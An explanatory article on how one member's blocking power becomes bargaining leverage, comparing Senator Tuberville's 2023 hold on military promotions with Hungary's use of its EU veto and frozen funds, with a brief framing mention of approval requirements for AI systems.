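# How one member's power to block becomes bargaining leverage: the Tuberville hold, Hungary's EU veto and sign-off over AI systems

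## What are a Senate hold and an EU veto, and how strong is each?

Many bodies that decide collectively give each member some power to block the rest. Some can act only when everyone agrees. Others can decide by majority, but their faster procedure works only if nobody objects. In both cases, each member's agreement is valuable to the others, so a member can ask for something in return for it.

Two disputes in 2023 involved such a right. Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, held up more than 400 military promotions to try to change the Pentagon's abortion policy. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, threatened to veto EU decisions supporting Ukraine while billions of euros of EU money for Hungary stayed frozen. Each man could object on his own, but their objections had very different legal force. The same difference matters in designing sign-off over AI systems, which requires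 a named person or body to approve a system before it may be trained, released or allowed to act.

### How the Senate approves thousands of people at once

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president appoints officers "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", a requirement that covers far more people than cabinet members and judges. In each two-year Congress, the Senate receives nominations for roughly 45,000 military appointments and promotions, and about 4,000 civilian nominations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations* (2025). Senators cannot look closely at so many names, so committees screen them (the Armed Services Committee handles the military ones), and the full Senate then approves most of them in large groups, or *en bloc*, without a recorded vote. On 23 May 2024, for example, it confirmed 1,940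 Air Force nominations in one step, according to Senate testimony by Elizabeth Rybicki, a specialist at the Service (*Senate Procedures to Confirm Nominees*, 2024).

Unanimous consent makes this possible. The majority leader, who schedules the Senate's business, asks the Senate to confirm a list of nominees, and the presiding officer asks whether any senator objects. If nobody does, the Senate has confirmed everyone on the list. One objection defeats the request. The Senate runs much of its other business the same way. Party leaders negotiate agreements on the order of business, the time for debate and the amendments senators may offer, and these also need every senator's assent, as a blog post from the LSE (2023) explains.

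Party leaders check with every senator before asking for unanimous consent, so that they don't first hear an objection on the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *Holds on Nominations* (2023), published during the Tuberville dispute, defines a hold as a message telling the party leader that the senator would object to such a request. It defines a blanket hold as one that covers a whole category, such as every nominee to one department.

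A hold has no legal force, and neither the Senate's rules nor its precedents mention holds. The practice developed in the late 1950s, when senators wrote to the majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, with routine requests about the schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate* (2017), the majority leader still decides whether to honour a hold and for how long. If the leader ignores a hold and asks for unanimous consent anyway, the senator has to object on the floor. The objection blocks the fast procedure for that request, but the nominee stays on the Senate's calendar, and a majority can still take up the nomination by the slow procedure.

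In practice, Senate leaders honour most holds, because a senator they ignore can retaliate by using up floor time, the hours in which the full Senate meets and a leader's scarcest resource. Leaders usually put the matter aside, move on to business that nobody opposes and try to settle the senator's concern. This makes a hold useful for bargaining, and political scientists call one placed to start a negotiation a "Mae West hold".

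### What it takes to confirm one nominee over an objection

The slow procedure centres on cloture, a vote to limit debate. Senate rules don't limit how long senators may debate a nomination, so without cloture an opponent could delay the final vote forever.

| Step | What it requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to take up the nomination | Simple majority, no debate | Moments, usually a voice vote |
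| Cloture motion | Signatures of 16 senators | Moments |
| Waiting period | Nothing; the Senate can do other work | Two session days |
| Cloture vote | Majority of those voting, by roll call | About 15 minutes |
| Remaining debate | Nothing | Up to 2 hours |
| Confirmation vote | Majority of those voting | About 15 minutes if by roll call |

A motion filed on a Monday therefore comes to a vote on Wednesday if the Senate also meets on Tuesday. This wait adds days but uses almost no floor time. For most nominees, the two votes and the debate take no more than about two and a half hours. The debate clock runs only while the Senate is in session and considering that nomination, so it stops during a recess. For the 21 most senior executive posts, the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts, the limit on debate is 30 hours instead of two.

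Two and a half hours per nominee is an upper bound, and a senator with no allies may not be able to make the Senate spend that long. If nobody wants to speak, the Senate can vote at once. The cloture vote must be a roll call, but the confirmation vote can be a quick voice vote unless a fifth of the senators present, which means at least 11, ask for a roll call. If there is no debate and both votes are roll calls, a nominee takes the Senate about half an hour.

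Until November 2013, holds on nominees were stronger because cloture on a nomination needed three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes. A senator with 40 like-minded colleagues could keep a nominee from ever reaching a final vote. The Senate then reinterpreted its rule so that a simple majority was enough for every nomination except those to the Supreme Court, and it extended the change to those in 2017. Bills still need three-fifths. In 2019 the Senate cut the debate that follows cloture from 30 hours to two for most posts. The Congressional Research Service observes that a hold's effectiveness had rested on the threat of a filibuster, the use of unlimited debate to block a vote, and on the difficulty of overcoming one. A determined majority can now always confirm the nominee it wants, so a hold on a nominee can only delay confirmation and take up the Senate's time.

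### Why numbers change everything

A hold on one nominee takes little time to overcome. If the president wants a certain general in a post and a majority agrees, an objection means a few days' wait and part of an afternoon of Senate floor time. The majority leader can file a cloture motion and move to other business until it is ready for a vote.

A hold is harder to overcome when it covers hundreds of people. Without unanimous consent, the Senate in 2023 had to take up each nominee separately. At two and a half hours each, a hundred nominees would need 250 hours of floor time, or about 31 eight-hour days with no other business. Even without debate, the votes would take about 50 hours. The 2023 hold covered several hundred officers.

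Leaders have one way to speed things up, which senators call stacking. The leader files cloture motions on several nominees on the same day, and all of them mature together two session days later. This avoids a separate wait for each nominee but doesn't reduce the votes or debate, because the Senate still has to finish with the first nominee before it can vote on cloture for the second. Rybicki describes three at a time as common, which means six roll calls, often spread over two days. Once the Senate has voted for cloture on a nominee, it can turn to other business only by unanimous consent. Withdrawing a cloture motion also takes unanimous consent, and the senator with the hold can refuse it in both cases.

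Rybicki's figures give a rough idea of how many nominees the Senate can get through in this way. In 2021 and 2022 it held cloture votes on 245 nominations, the most in any full Congress in her table, which starts in 2003. In 2007 and 2008 it held a cloture vote on only one. Votes connected with nominations took place on 202 days in 2021 and 2022 and made up 59% of all roll calls. The Senate was already working at that pace, largely on judges and senior civilians, so it had little time for several hundred officers whom it would normally have approved in a few minutes.

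So the strength of a hold depends on how many people it covers and what else the majority wants to do with its time. The majority can still individually confirm the few nominees whose absence hurts most while the rest wait. When a session ends at the end of the year, nominations the Senate has not acted on go back to the president, who would have to send them again. The Senate can waive that rule, but the waiver also needs unanimous consent.

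In September 2025 the Senate changed its procedure so that a simple majority can confirm many executive nominees in one vote, but the change does not cover the long lists of routine military promotions (Congressional Research Service, *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc*, 2025).

### Who decides what in the European Union

The right that Hungary used comes from the EU's treaties, and it operates in institutions with confusingly similar names.

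The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes and carries out laws and judges whether a country has met the conditions for receiving its EU funds. The Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. It adopts laws, in most fields jointly with the elected European Parliament. The European Council is a separate body of heads of state or government that usually meets four times a year. It sets the EU's political direction but does not legislate (Council of the European Union, *The Council's role in EU decision-making*).

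Hungary's government therefore has a vote among the ministers and a seat among the leaders, but it cannot veto the Commission's decision on its funds. In December 2023, a decision about Ukraine and a decision about Hungarian money came within a day of each other. Formally, they were separate decisions, made by different bodies under different rules.

A single government cannot veto most decisions of the Council of the European Union and needs allies to block them. By default, a decision passes by qualified majority, which requires votes in favour from at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) that together contain at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council decides about 80% of its legislative work this way, according to its page *How does the Council vote?* When it acts without a proposal from the Commission or from the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, the first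 threshold rises to 72% of its members.

Unanimity covers a shorter list of subjects that governments regard as sensitive, including foreign and security policy, the admission of new members, the harmonisation of indirect taxes such as VAT, the EU's long-term budget and its sources of revenue, new rights for EU citizens, and parts of justice policy and social protection. Decisions on Ukraine involved several of these subjects. Sanctions are part of foreign policy, opening membership talks was a step towards admitting a new member, and the €50 billion in aid that Hungary blocked afterwards depended on a change to the long-term budget.

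Defenders of the rule usually argue that the EU is a union of sovereign states, which should not have decisions forced on them in matters central to their sovereignty. Heinz and Batista Cabanas report in *The unanimity trap*, a Euronews explainer, that supporters also credit the rule with protecting small countries against large ones. The treaties deliberately include the veto, whereas senators found the hold in gaps in the Senate's rules.

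### Voting no, abstaining and staying away

When the Council decides by unanimity, a government that dislikes a proposal can abstain and let it pass. Under Article 238 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), abstentions by members "present in person or represented" do not prevent the Council from adopting an act that requires unanimity. Unanimity therefore means that nobody votes against, and fourteen votes in favour with thirteen abstentions would be enough in principle. The same fourteen votes would fail under a qualified majority, which needs fifteen in favour, so abstaining there has the practical effect of voting no.

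Foreign policy decisions allow a more elaborate form of abstention. Under Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, a government can attach a formal declaration to its abstention. It then does not have to apply the decision itself, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union and must not work against it. The decision fails if the governments making such declarations represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the population. This lets a government with a real objection of principle stay out while the others act. It is fair to ask why a government votes no instead, since that stops the others as well.

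The effect of a member's absence is less clear. A minister who cannot attend a Council meeting may ask one other member to vote in his or her place, and the Council can vote as long as a majority of its members is present. Article 238 mentions members who are present or represented but has no rule for one who is neither. The European Council normally decides by consensus, which means that the leaders talk until nobody objects and hold no formal vote. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Council and the European Council* distinguishes this from the unanimity that the treaties require for particular decisions. In practice, the difference matters little to a leader who wants to block, because an open objection is enough in either case.

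In December 2023 Orbán left the room and the other European Council leaders took the decision on Ukraine without him. EU Monitor's reference page *European Council decides by consensus* says that consensus should be impossible when a leader is absent, but notes that the European Council has no formal rules for the case. A leader who steps out has in effect abstained, though Thu Nguyen of the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, pointed out to Euronews that this works only if the blocking leader leaves willingly.

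### Slowed down or stopped

If a senator refuses to lift a hold, 51 senators who are willing to spend the time can still confirm every nominee on the list, and the objector has no legal way to stop them. In the EU, 26 governments cannot adopt a decision that requires unanimity while the 27th objects, however long they wait. They can look for another legal form or another source of money. Even the treaty clause that lets leaders move more foreign policy decisions to a qualified majority requires a unanimous vote.

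The Hungarian government's right was therefore much stronger. It was also narrower, since a senator can place a hold on almost any nomination or bill, while a government can veto only decisions for which the treaties require unanimity. Both rights have most of their effect before anyone votes. A majority leader who knows of a hold usually does not ask for consent. In Brussels, the ambassadors who prepare Council meetings can indicate beforehand how their ministers will vote, which helps the country chairing the meetings judge whether a decision is ready. Counts of formal vetoes therefore probably miss a good deal of bargaining. The best-known count, by Michal Ovádek of University College London, stood at 48 when Heinz and Batista Cabanas reported it, including 21 vetoes by Hungary and seven by Poland, the next highest.

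Neither set of rules contains much about what a blocker may ask for. A senator's standard notice of objection has a blank for "the following reasons", and nobody checks whether they relate to the nominee. Senators have openly announced holds to win concessions from the executive branch on unrelated matters, and the Congressional Research Service lists this among the ordinary uses of holds, along with getting more time to read the file. Making approval of one thing depend on a concession about another is called linkage, and the Senate's rules allow it.

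The EU treaties require a government to give reasons for blocking a decision in one case. When foreign policy decisions go by qualified majority, a government can still stop the vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy", and the High Representative must then look for a solution it can accept. Where unanimity applies, a government that votes no need not give a reason. Kiorri and Yilmaz, in *Is the EU done with member states using vetoes*, another Euronews piece, conclude that no formal safeguard separates a veto in defence of sovereignty from one used as leverage over something else. Patrick Müller, a professor of European studies in Vienna, made the same point to Heinz and Batista Cabanas and added that Hungary tries to "veil" the link between its vetoes and its demands. Admitting the link would expose a government to the charge of abusing its treaty rights, so governments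 insist that each veto concerns only the decision at hand. A senator has no such reason for discretion and can state the demand in public.

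## What did Senator Tuberville's hold block, and what did he get for it?

Tuberville stated his demand publicly before he placed the hold. In November 2022 he heard that the Pentagon was considering covering costs for service members who travelled for an abortion. He warned the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, that he would hold Austin's most senior nominees if the plan went ahead. Austin adopted the policy in February 2023, and that month Tuberville began to block every promotion of a general or admiral.

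### The travel policy and the demand

In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and several states then restricted abortion. Nearly 250,000 troops lived in those states, including about 40% of the women in the armed forces, according to Defense One's *Hundreds of promotions approved after Tuberville drops hold*. By November of that year the Pentagon's leaders had evidence that the new laws were hurting recruitment and retention.

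Austin's policy let service members take leave that did not count against their normal allowance and claim a daily payment while they travelled for treatment, according to one of its defenders in the Congressional Record (2023), the official transcript of debates. It paid for travel for abortion and in vitro fertilisation but not for the treatment itself, and commanders did not ask what the treatment was.

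Tuberville argued that paying for the trip broke a federal statute that forbids the Pentagon to spend money on abortions except in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother. The Justice Department had found the policy lawful. According to *Senate Holds on Military Promotions* (2023), a fact sheet by the Senate Armed Services Committee's Democratic staff, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reached the same conclusion in September 2023. By late October nobody had challenged the policy in court.

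Tuberville told the Senate on 25 April that Austin could end the policy that day and that he would then lift the hold, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests--Executive Calendar* (2023). He also invited Democrats to bring a bill authorising the policy to a vote. They replied that he should try to pass a bill abolishing it. Either bill would probably have failed. The Armed Services Committee rejected repeal twice that year, and a bill endorsing the policy would have needed 60 votes in a Senate where Democrats and their allies had 51. According to the committee's Democratic staff, Senate leaders offered Tuberville a floor vote on repeal and he turned it down. A defeat would have left the policy in place and made the hold harder to defend.

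Tuberville did not object to the officers themselves. He told the Senate in November that he supported many of them, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had pointed out in April that he had not objected to any of them individually. He did argue that the military had too many generals, by his count one for every 1,400 enlisted troops, compared with one for every 6,000 in the Second World War. But he never made cutting the number of generals a condition for lifting the hold.

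Senators had rarely placed blanket holds on the military's top ranks. GAO's May 2025 report *Military Generals and Admirals* identifies only one besides Tuberville's between January 2014 and September 2024, a two-week hold in July 2020 that affected 42 officers.

### From 184 officers to more than 400

Democrats first tried to confirm the officers by unanimous consent. On 25 April Senator Elizabeth Warren made 35 requests covering all 184 officers then waiting, according to her office's *Warren Ramps Up Pressure for Senate to Confirm Military Nominations* (2023). She began with the admiral nominated as the American military representative to NATO. Tuberville objected, counting it as the Democrats' fourth attempt to break the hold, and promised to come to the floor "as many times as it takes".

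These requests were unlikely to succeed because each needed Tuberville's consent, and he had announced that he would refuse it. They did put on record, nominee by nominee, that he was the one blocking confirmation.

The list grew with every batch of promotions the committee approved. It stood at 273 in late August, and Politico Pro's *Stalled military nominations grow to over 300 after Tuberville's hold* soon put it at 301, with the most in the Air Force (98) and the Army (91). The committee's staff counted 367 on 26 October, 288 of them for a first or second star. Gordon (2023) reported in *Senate Confirms Hundreds of Generals, But 7 Top USAF, USSF Leaders Still* that 455 nominations were pending on 5 December, the day Tuberville gave way. GAO counted 447 for the whole period, but it counted people rather than nominations, and an officer can receive more than one nomination.

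The most visible vacancies were in the top military posts. The law limits how long the head of a military service may stay in the post, so the Pentagon could not keep the incumbents on. The commandant of the Marine Corps left in July, leaving the Corps without a confirmed leader for the first time in more than a century. The heads of the Army and Navy left within weeks. By the end of the summer, interim officers held three of the eight seats on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military advisers, and the chairman, General Mark Milley, was due to retire at the end of September.

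### How long would it take to vote on everyone?

Tuberville argued until the end that he was not stopping anybody's confirmation, because the Senate could vote on the nominees one at a time. "We can vote on every one of these people," he told Warren in April.

Jack Reed, the Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, asked the Congressional Research Service how long that would take. In a memo dated 23 August, the service estimated that the 273 military nominations on the Senate's calendar the day before would take 689 hours and 20 minutes of floor time.

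At two and a half hours per nominee, the debate and votes would have taken 682.5 hours. Calling up each nomination and filing the cloture motion would have taken another minute and a half, adding 6.8 hours in total. The Senate would also have had to wait two session days before it could vote on the first motions. Working on nothing else, it would have needed about 89 days at eight hours a day, or 30 days and 17 hours around the clock.

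The estimate depends on how hard the opponents fight. It counts the full two hours of debate for every nominee. Without any debate, the same method gives about 143 hours, or 18 eight-hour days. But the Service also assumed that the Senate would agree to skip the reading of each cloture motion and the quorum roll call before each cloture vote. Both shortcuts need unanimous consent, so Tuberville alone could have blocked them. With ten or so allies, he could also have forced roll calls each time the Senate moved to nominations and back, which would have added another 136.5 hours. It is doubtful that he could have found that many allies by November, when members of his own party were openly opposing him.

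Tuberville's spokesman, Steven Stafford, disputed the total. He told White (2023), in *700 hours of voting required to bypass Tuberville hold*, that a confirmation should take two hours, which would put the list under 600 hours. He added that the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, set the schedule and could change the Senate's rules to go faster. He also complained that the Senate had taken more than 80 days off that year. By November, Tuberville put the figure above 90.

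By the Service's estimate, senators could have cleared August's list if they had given up every one of those days. So Tuberville's reply was true, and less absurd than his critics suggested. But clearing the list this way would have required the Senate to spend a year's recesses on promotions it normally approved without a recorded vote. The committee's staff also expected about 400 more promotions before the end of the year.

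Some Republicans suggested voting on only the most important posts, but Democrats resisted. According to Bertrand's *Tuberville's hold on military promotions would take hundreds of hours to process*, Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, objected that officers are supposed to eat last, and that confirming only the service chiefs would leave Tuberville free to punish everyone below them. Democrats probably had a tactical reason too, since each senior vacancy the majority filled by itself would reduce the pressure on Tuberville to give up.

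### Six confirmations in the autumn

With Milley's retirement ten days away, the Democrats changed their minds. The Senate confirmed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs on 20 September, and the next day it confirmed General Randy George as head of the Army and General Eric Smith as head of the Marine Corps (Loewenson 2023, *Three top military leaders confirmed after Senate deal*).

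Both sides claimed credit. Reed said Schumer had outmanoeuvred Tuberville. Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, later said that he and Tuberville had made Schumer act. Republicans had been preparing to force a vote themselves, with a cloture motion that Tuberville supported. In his *Reed Statement on Blocked Military Promotions*, Reed complained that Tuberville had been willing to file a cloture motion and then voted against cloture on Brown a few hours later.

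The three votes showed that the hold had limited power to block any single officer, but they didn't help the nearly 300 others, and they left new gaps. Smith's old job as assistant commandant stayed empty because his successor was also on the list, so he did both jobs. In late October he had a heart attack. The timing doesn't show that the workload caused it, but the Marine Corps had no confirmed deputy to take over. On 2 November the Senate confirmed Christopher Mahoney as assistant commandant, along with the new heads of the Navy and the Air Force, Lisa Franchetti and David Allvin.

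### Republicans take him at his word

The evening before those votes, Sullivan and three other Republicans, Joni Ernst of Iowa, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina and Todd Young of Indiana, went to the floor to test Tuberville's promise. All four had served in the military and opposed the travel policy, and Ernst had introduced the bill to repeal it. Sullivan reminded the Senate that on 6 September Tuberville had invited senators to bring nominees up "one at a time". For about five hours, the group offered 61 officers individually and asked the Senate to approve each by voice vote.

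Tuberville objected every time. Graham began with Laura Lenderman, a tanker pilot with 3,000 flying hours whom the Air Force wanted as deputy commander in the Pacific, and went on to Frederick Kacher, the nominee to command the Seventh Fleet. After the second objection, Graham warned that they would do this 376 times, once for each officer on the list that day.

In the Congressional Record for that night, Tuberville insists that he would be happy to vote on the nominees one by one. Yet he refused the four Republicans' offer to consider them individually, which is consistent only if he meant a recorded vote at the end of the slow procedure. Their offer still required his consent to skip the cloture steps. If he had given it, the Senate could have cleared the list in a few long evenings and his hold would have lost its leverage. Sullivan argued two weeks later that the offer already went beyond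 normal practice. His staff had found only two recorded votes on a brigadier general in half a century.

Beyond the harm the hold was doing, Graham objected that the officers had not made the policy, could not change it, and were legally obliged to obey the civilians who had made it. He said Tuberville could go to court if he thought the policy illegal. He also argued that any senator could find some policy to object to. He imagined a Republican president restoring the "Mexico City policy", which limits American funding for foreign organisations involved in abortion, and a Democrat responding with a hold on every officer. He warned that if both parties kept using the tactic, it would wreck the promotion system.

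Tuberville replied that a hold was "the only power" a senator in the minority has. He said others had held military nominees before, and that those disputes had ended sooner because the administration negotiated, whereas this time there had been "zero negotiation". The committee's Democratic staff disagreed, pointing to several calls from Austin, regular contact between their offices and the offer of a floor vote. Both accounts can be true, because Austin was willing to talk to Tuberville but there is no sign that he ever offered to change the policy.

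### The proposed swap

Sullivan wanted Tuberville to release the officers and instead hold the nominee for under secretary of defence for policy, a civilian whom Sullivan described as in charge of the issue. This would have put the pressure on the administration and spared officers who had no say in the matter.

The civilian was less closely tied to the policy than Sullivan made it sound. The Pentagon's personnel, health and legal offices supplied the material for its July briefing to the committee on the policy. A hold on one civilian would also have been much easier to overcome. It would have let Tuberville keep protesting without blocking the officers, but he had little reason to accept it while he still hoped to get the policy reversed.

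The group returned on 15 November, after Kaine had tried again on 9 November with requests covering 364 nominations. The swap was still under discussion, and the backlog was about to reach 450. According to the Congressional Record for that night, Graham had also been looking into a lawsuit and believed that the Speaker of the House had standing to bring one. He mentioned the annual defence bill as another route, because the House version abolished the travel policy and the Senate version left it in place. Sullivan added letters from the Veterans of Foreign Wars, the American Legion and the Military Officers Association of America calling for an end to the hold. Tuberville was not persuaded.

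### What the delay did to the forces and to families

GAO's report is the best evidence on the harm because its auditors examined it after the event and had no stake in the dispute. Of the 447 officers, 85 were up for three- or four-star posts. The leaders of four of the five services gave up their posts before the Senate had confirmed a successor. The Pentagon filled other vacancies with deputies, colonels and civilians. The Navy's second-ranking admiral did the top job as well as the deputy's, which left less time to visit the fleet and meet foreign counterparts. The Army Reserve put colonels into jobs meant for one-star generals, but the colonels lacked the legal authority that comes with confirmation and had to refer matters to their superiors.

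Some effects outlasted the hold. Officers need a year in a rank before a promotion board can consider them, and 24 of the Army's new one-star generals had not completed that year by October 2024. The Army then had too few candidates for its two-star posts and expected an unusually large number the following year.

Officers also lost pay. GAO estimated that promotion raised monthly basic pay by an average of $2,106 for a colonel becoming a one-star general and $350 for a three-star officer becoming a four-star. The committee's staff pointed out that there was no mechanism for back pay. Stafford replied that Congress could easily create one.

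The hold's effects on families varied widely. The Marine Corps cancelled one general's move after his household goods had gone to the new base. Some Air Force generals had sold their homes and were paying for storage while they lived in temporary housing. One Space Force general spent months apart from his spouse because he had to postpone retirement until the Senate confirmed his replacement. Other families barely noticed, particularly in the National Guard, where many of the promotions involved no move.

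The services found ways to reduce the hold's effects. By September the Air Force had put 41 of its 57 one- and two-star nominees into their new jobs without the new rank. The Navy created a special assistant's post so that one officer's daughter could start the school year in the right place.

The main dispute was over whether the hold harmed readiness. Austin, the heads of the military departments and seven former defence secretaries from administrations of both parties warned of a risk to national security. Tuberville answered in April by quoting the commander of American forces in the Pacific, who had told the committee that the hold had "no impact" on readiness. GAO reviewed six of the Pentagon's readiness reports to Congress, covering 2023 and early 2024, and found no mention of the hold as a problem for units. Tuberville took this as proof that the effect had been "zero".

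The readiness reports measure only whether units such as fighter squadrons have enough people, equipment, supplies and training, so a headquarters with an acting commander could function badly for months without affecting those figures. GAO did find that the hold disrupted leadership across the Defense Department. It invited 12 senior civilian and military leaders to give evidence on readiness, but all declined or did not reply. Warnings of lasting strategic damage therefore remain unproven, though the hold clearly harmed careers and households.

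The widely repeated forecast that the hold would affect nearly 90% of generals and admirals by the end of the year came from the committee's Democratic staff. They added 650 officers who would need Senate approval for a new post to 110 who would have to do two jobs or serve temporarily, out of a total of 852. The forecast assumed that nothing would change, but the hold ended before the year did.

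### The threat of a new rule

The plan that ended the hold did not need Tuberville's agreement. Alabama Public Radio (2023) reported that Democrats had proposed a resolution that would have let the Senate confirm military nominees in groups for the rest of the congressional term. Stafford had said in September that Schumer could do essentially the same thing.

Democrats needed nine Republican votes to pass the temporary exception, according to News From The States. Many Republicans disliked it because the right to object is one of the minority's main protections, and one exception might become a model for others. By early December, however, enough of them were expected to vote for it, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Tuberville could now keep his hold and see the Senate bypass it, or lift it and spare his party the vote.

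Tuberville told Republican colleagues over lunch on 5 December that he was releasing every nominee below four-star rank. "All of us are against a rule change in the Senate," he told reporters. Within hours the Senate confirmed 425 officers, who had waited up to ten months, by unanimous consent.

He kept his hold on 11 four-star posts, including the second-in-command of several services and the heads of Cyber Command, Space Command and Northern Command, which defends North America. He thought these posts were senior enough to deserve individual votes, and he expected to vote for most of the nominees. But on 19 December, as senators hurried to finish for the year, the Senate approved all 11 by voice vote, without individual roll calls, according to Axios' *Senate confirms final military promotions after Tuberville's blockade* (2023). Tuberville said he would keep holding the Pentagon's civilian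 nominees, Inside Defense reported, and the travel policy did not change.

Tuberville got no concession for the hold. The Daily Hampshire Gazette noted that he had not even obtained the change he wanted in the defence bill. He told reporters, "We got all we could get," and when CNN's reporter asked about regrets he called the result "pretty much a draw", according to Mediaite's *Tuberville Insists 'It Was Pretty Much a Draw' After He Caves*. Two days after lifting most of the hold, he told Joseph (2023) of Fox News that he "couldn't get anybody to negotiate". Schumer told the Senate that Tuberville had "nothing to show" for ten months of delay, and as far as the policy goes, he was right. Tuberville had drawn attention to the policy and could point to a few recorded votes on the Joint Chiefs, which Republicans had demanded, but neither was what he had asked for in February.

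### The policy after January 2025

President Trump's administration reversed the travel policy early in 2025, according to the Dayton Daily News article *Tuberville's military promotion hold disrupted family lives but did not hurt readiness*, published that May. The policy had been in force for about two years, including the whole of the hold.

It is hard to credit the hold with ending the travel policy. The administration Tuberville was pressing never gave way, as he acknowledged in May 2025 when he complained that it could have reversed the policy but chose not to. The change came from a new president whose party had opposed the policy from the start. Ernst and Graham, who fought the hold on the Senate floor, wanted the policy gone as much as Tuberville did, and the Republican House had already voted to abolish it. When Graham cited the Mexico City policy, he assumed that a Republican president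 would routinely undo a Democrat's decisions on abortion. Austin had made the travel policy by memo, so his successor could withdraw it without Congress.

The new administration would very probably have reversed the policy even without ten months of headlines about the hold. The headlines may have made the reversal a higher priority, but nothing in the record supports that.

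## Was Hungary paid to lift its veto on Ukraine?

Tuberville stated his demand publicly, and the Pentagon refused to meet it. In Hungary's case, the two sides dispute whether it lifted its veto in exchange for anything. On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary could claim up to €10.2 billion of its frozen EU funds. On 14 December Orbán left the room while the other leaders in the European Council agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. A few hours later he blocked a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, which he accepted only on 1 February 2024.

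The Commission denies that it bought Orbán's consent by releasing EU funds to Hungary, and the European Parliament has taken it to court over the release. The order of events is consistent with a purchase, but nobody has proved one. The release alone did not secure the aid to Ukraine.

### Three freezes at once

National governments spend much of the EU's budget, on projects such as roads and training schemes, and claim the money back from Brussels. The EU relies on national auditors, prosecutors and courts to catch fraud, so it has reason to worry when a government weakens them. The EU has frozen more than €30 billion meant for Hungary under three sets of rules, according to European Law Blog's *Who Bears the Costs of Systemic Rule of Law Breaches?* Each set has its own conditions and procedure for releasing the money.

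| Rules | What Hungary had to do | Who decides on release | Money affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Provisions Regulation, for regional and related funds | Satisfy the Commission on judicial independence, academic freedom, asylum and its "child-protection" law | The Commission alone | €21.9 billion |
| Conditionality Regulation, which protects the EU budget | Fix problems with public procurement, prosecutions, conflicts of interest and corruption | The Council, by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission | About €6.3 billion of the same €21.9 billion |
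| Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's post-pandemic fund | Meet 27 "super milestones", including four on the courts | The Commission, after a payment request | Roughly €10 billion |

The demands on the courts mattered most in December 2023. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Hungary* (2023) lists four problems that the Commission had found a year earlier. The head of the office that runs the courts, elected by parliament, could influence judges' careers with little supervision. The president of the Supreme Court, the Kúria, had wide discretion over appointments and the allocation of cases. The Kúria could declare it unlawful for a lower court to refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice. Public authorities could challenge final judgments before the Constitutional Court.

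The governments that wanted Orbán's vote on Ukraine could ease the Conditionality Regulation freeze through the Council if the Commission proposed it. They had no such power over money held back under the Charter condition, the Common Provisions Regulation's requirement to respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission made that decision, and it was supposed to consider only whether Hungary had met the requirements. Releasing that money in exchange for a vote on Ukraine would have meant using the Commission's power for a purpose the rules do not authorize.

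The freezes also put pressure on people who had no say in the matter, much as Tuberville's hold did on the officers. Under the Conditionality Regulation, the Council barred new EU grants to universities that Hungary had transferred to "public interest trusts", whose boards the government had filled with its own politicians. According to European Law Blog, this affected 21 universities with about 60% of Hungary's students and staff. Six of the universities sued, but the EU's General Court dismissed their cases, ruling that the EU can withhold money without showing that the recipients did anything wrong.

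### The package deal of December 2022

A year before the disputed release, EU governments had made a fairly open trade with Hungary. The EU wanted to lend Ukraine €18 billion for 2023 and to introduce a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large companies. The tax needed unanimity because EU tax laws require it, and the loan needed it because governments wanted to guarantee it from the EU's long-term budget. Hungary objected to both, saying that it opposed more joint EU borrowing and that the tax would make its economy less competitive.

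At the same time, the Council had to decide how much of Hungary's regional money to suspend under the Conditionality Regulation. In September 2022 the Commission had proposed suspending 65% of the commitments in three programmes, about €7.5 billion. Hungary promised 17 remedies, but on 30 November the Commission found that it had not done enough and kept the proposal at 65%. Hungary also needed the Council to approve its recovery plan, then worth €5.8 billion in grants, before the end of the year, or it would permanently lose 70% of that money.

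On 6 December Hungary vetoed the loan at a meeting of finance ministers. The other governments began preparing to guarantee it without Hungary and delayed their decisions on the Hungarian files. On 12 December the member states' ambassadors settled all four issues together. Hungary dropped its objections to the loan and the tax, and the others approved the recovery plan and cut the suspension from 65% to 55%, or from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion. The Council formally adopted the suspension and approved the plan on 15 December.

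The Council justified the lower figure by citing the remedies Hungary had already carried out. That may have been part of the reason, but the Commission had looked at the same remedies and still recommended 65%. The governments that reduced the figure also needed Hungary's vote. The timing and the €1.2 billion reduction are hard to explain without the vetoes.

The gain was modest, though. Approval of the recovery plan saved Hungary's claim to the grants but released no cash, since Hungary still had to meet the 27 super milestones. Its partners got the loan and the tax while leaving most of the freeze in place. Still, Orbán had learned that objecting to a decision about Ukraine could move a decision about Hungarian money, and the other governments had learned that a fairly small concession could end an objection.

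### The release of 13 December 2023

Hungary passed a judicial reform in May 2023. The reform gave the National Judicial Council, a body that judges elect, more power over the head of the courts office. It also changed how the Kúria allocates cases, ended the Kúria's review of questions for the EU court, and stopped public authorities from taking final judgments to the Constitutional Court. On 18 July Hungary told the Commission that it now met the conditions on its courts. The Commission had three months to assess this claim and asked for clarifications several times, according to its press release, which IEU Monitoring reprinted.

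On 13 December the Commission accepted that Hungary had met the Charter condition on judicial independence, which let Hungary claim up to €10.2 billion. Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, said that the judicial reforms were in "full compliance" with the requirements, as DW's *European Commission unfreezes billions in funds for Hungary* reported. The same day, the Commission refused to propose easing the Council's measures under the Conditionality Regulation, because Hungary had not formally notified any new remedies.

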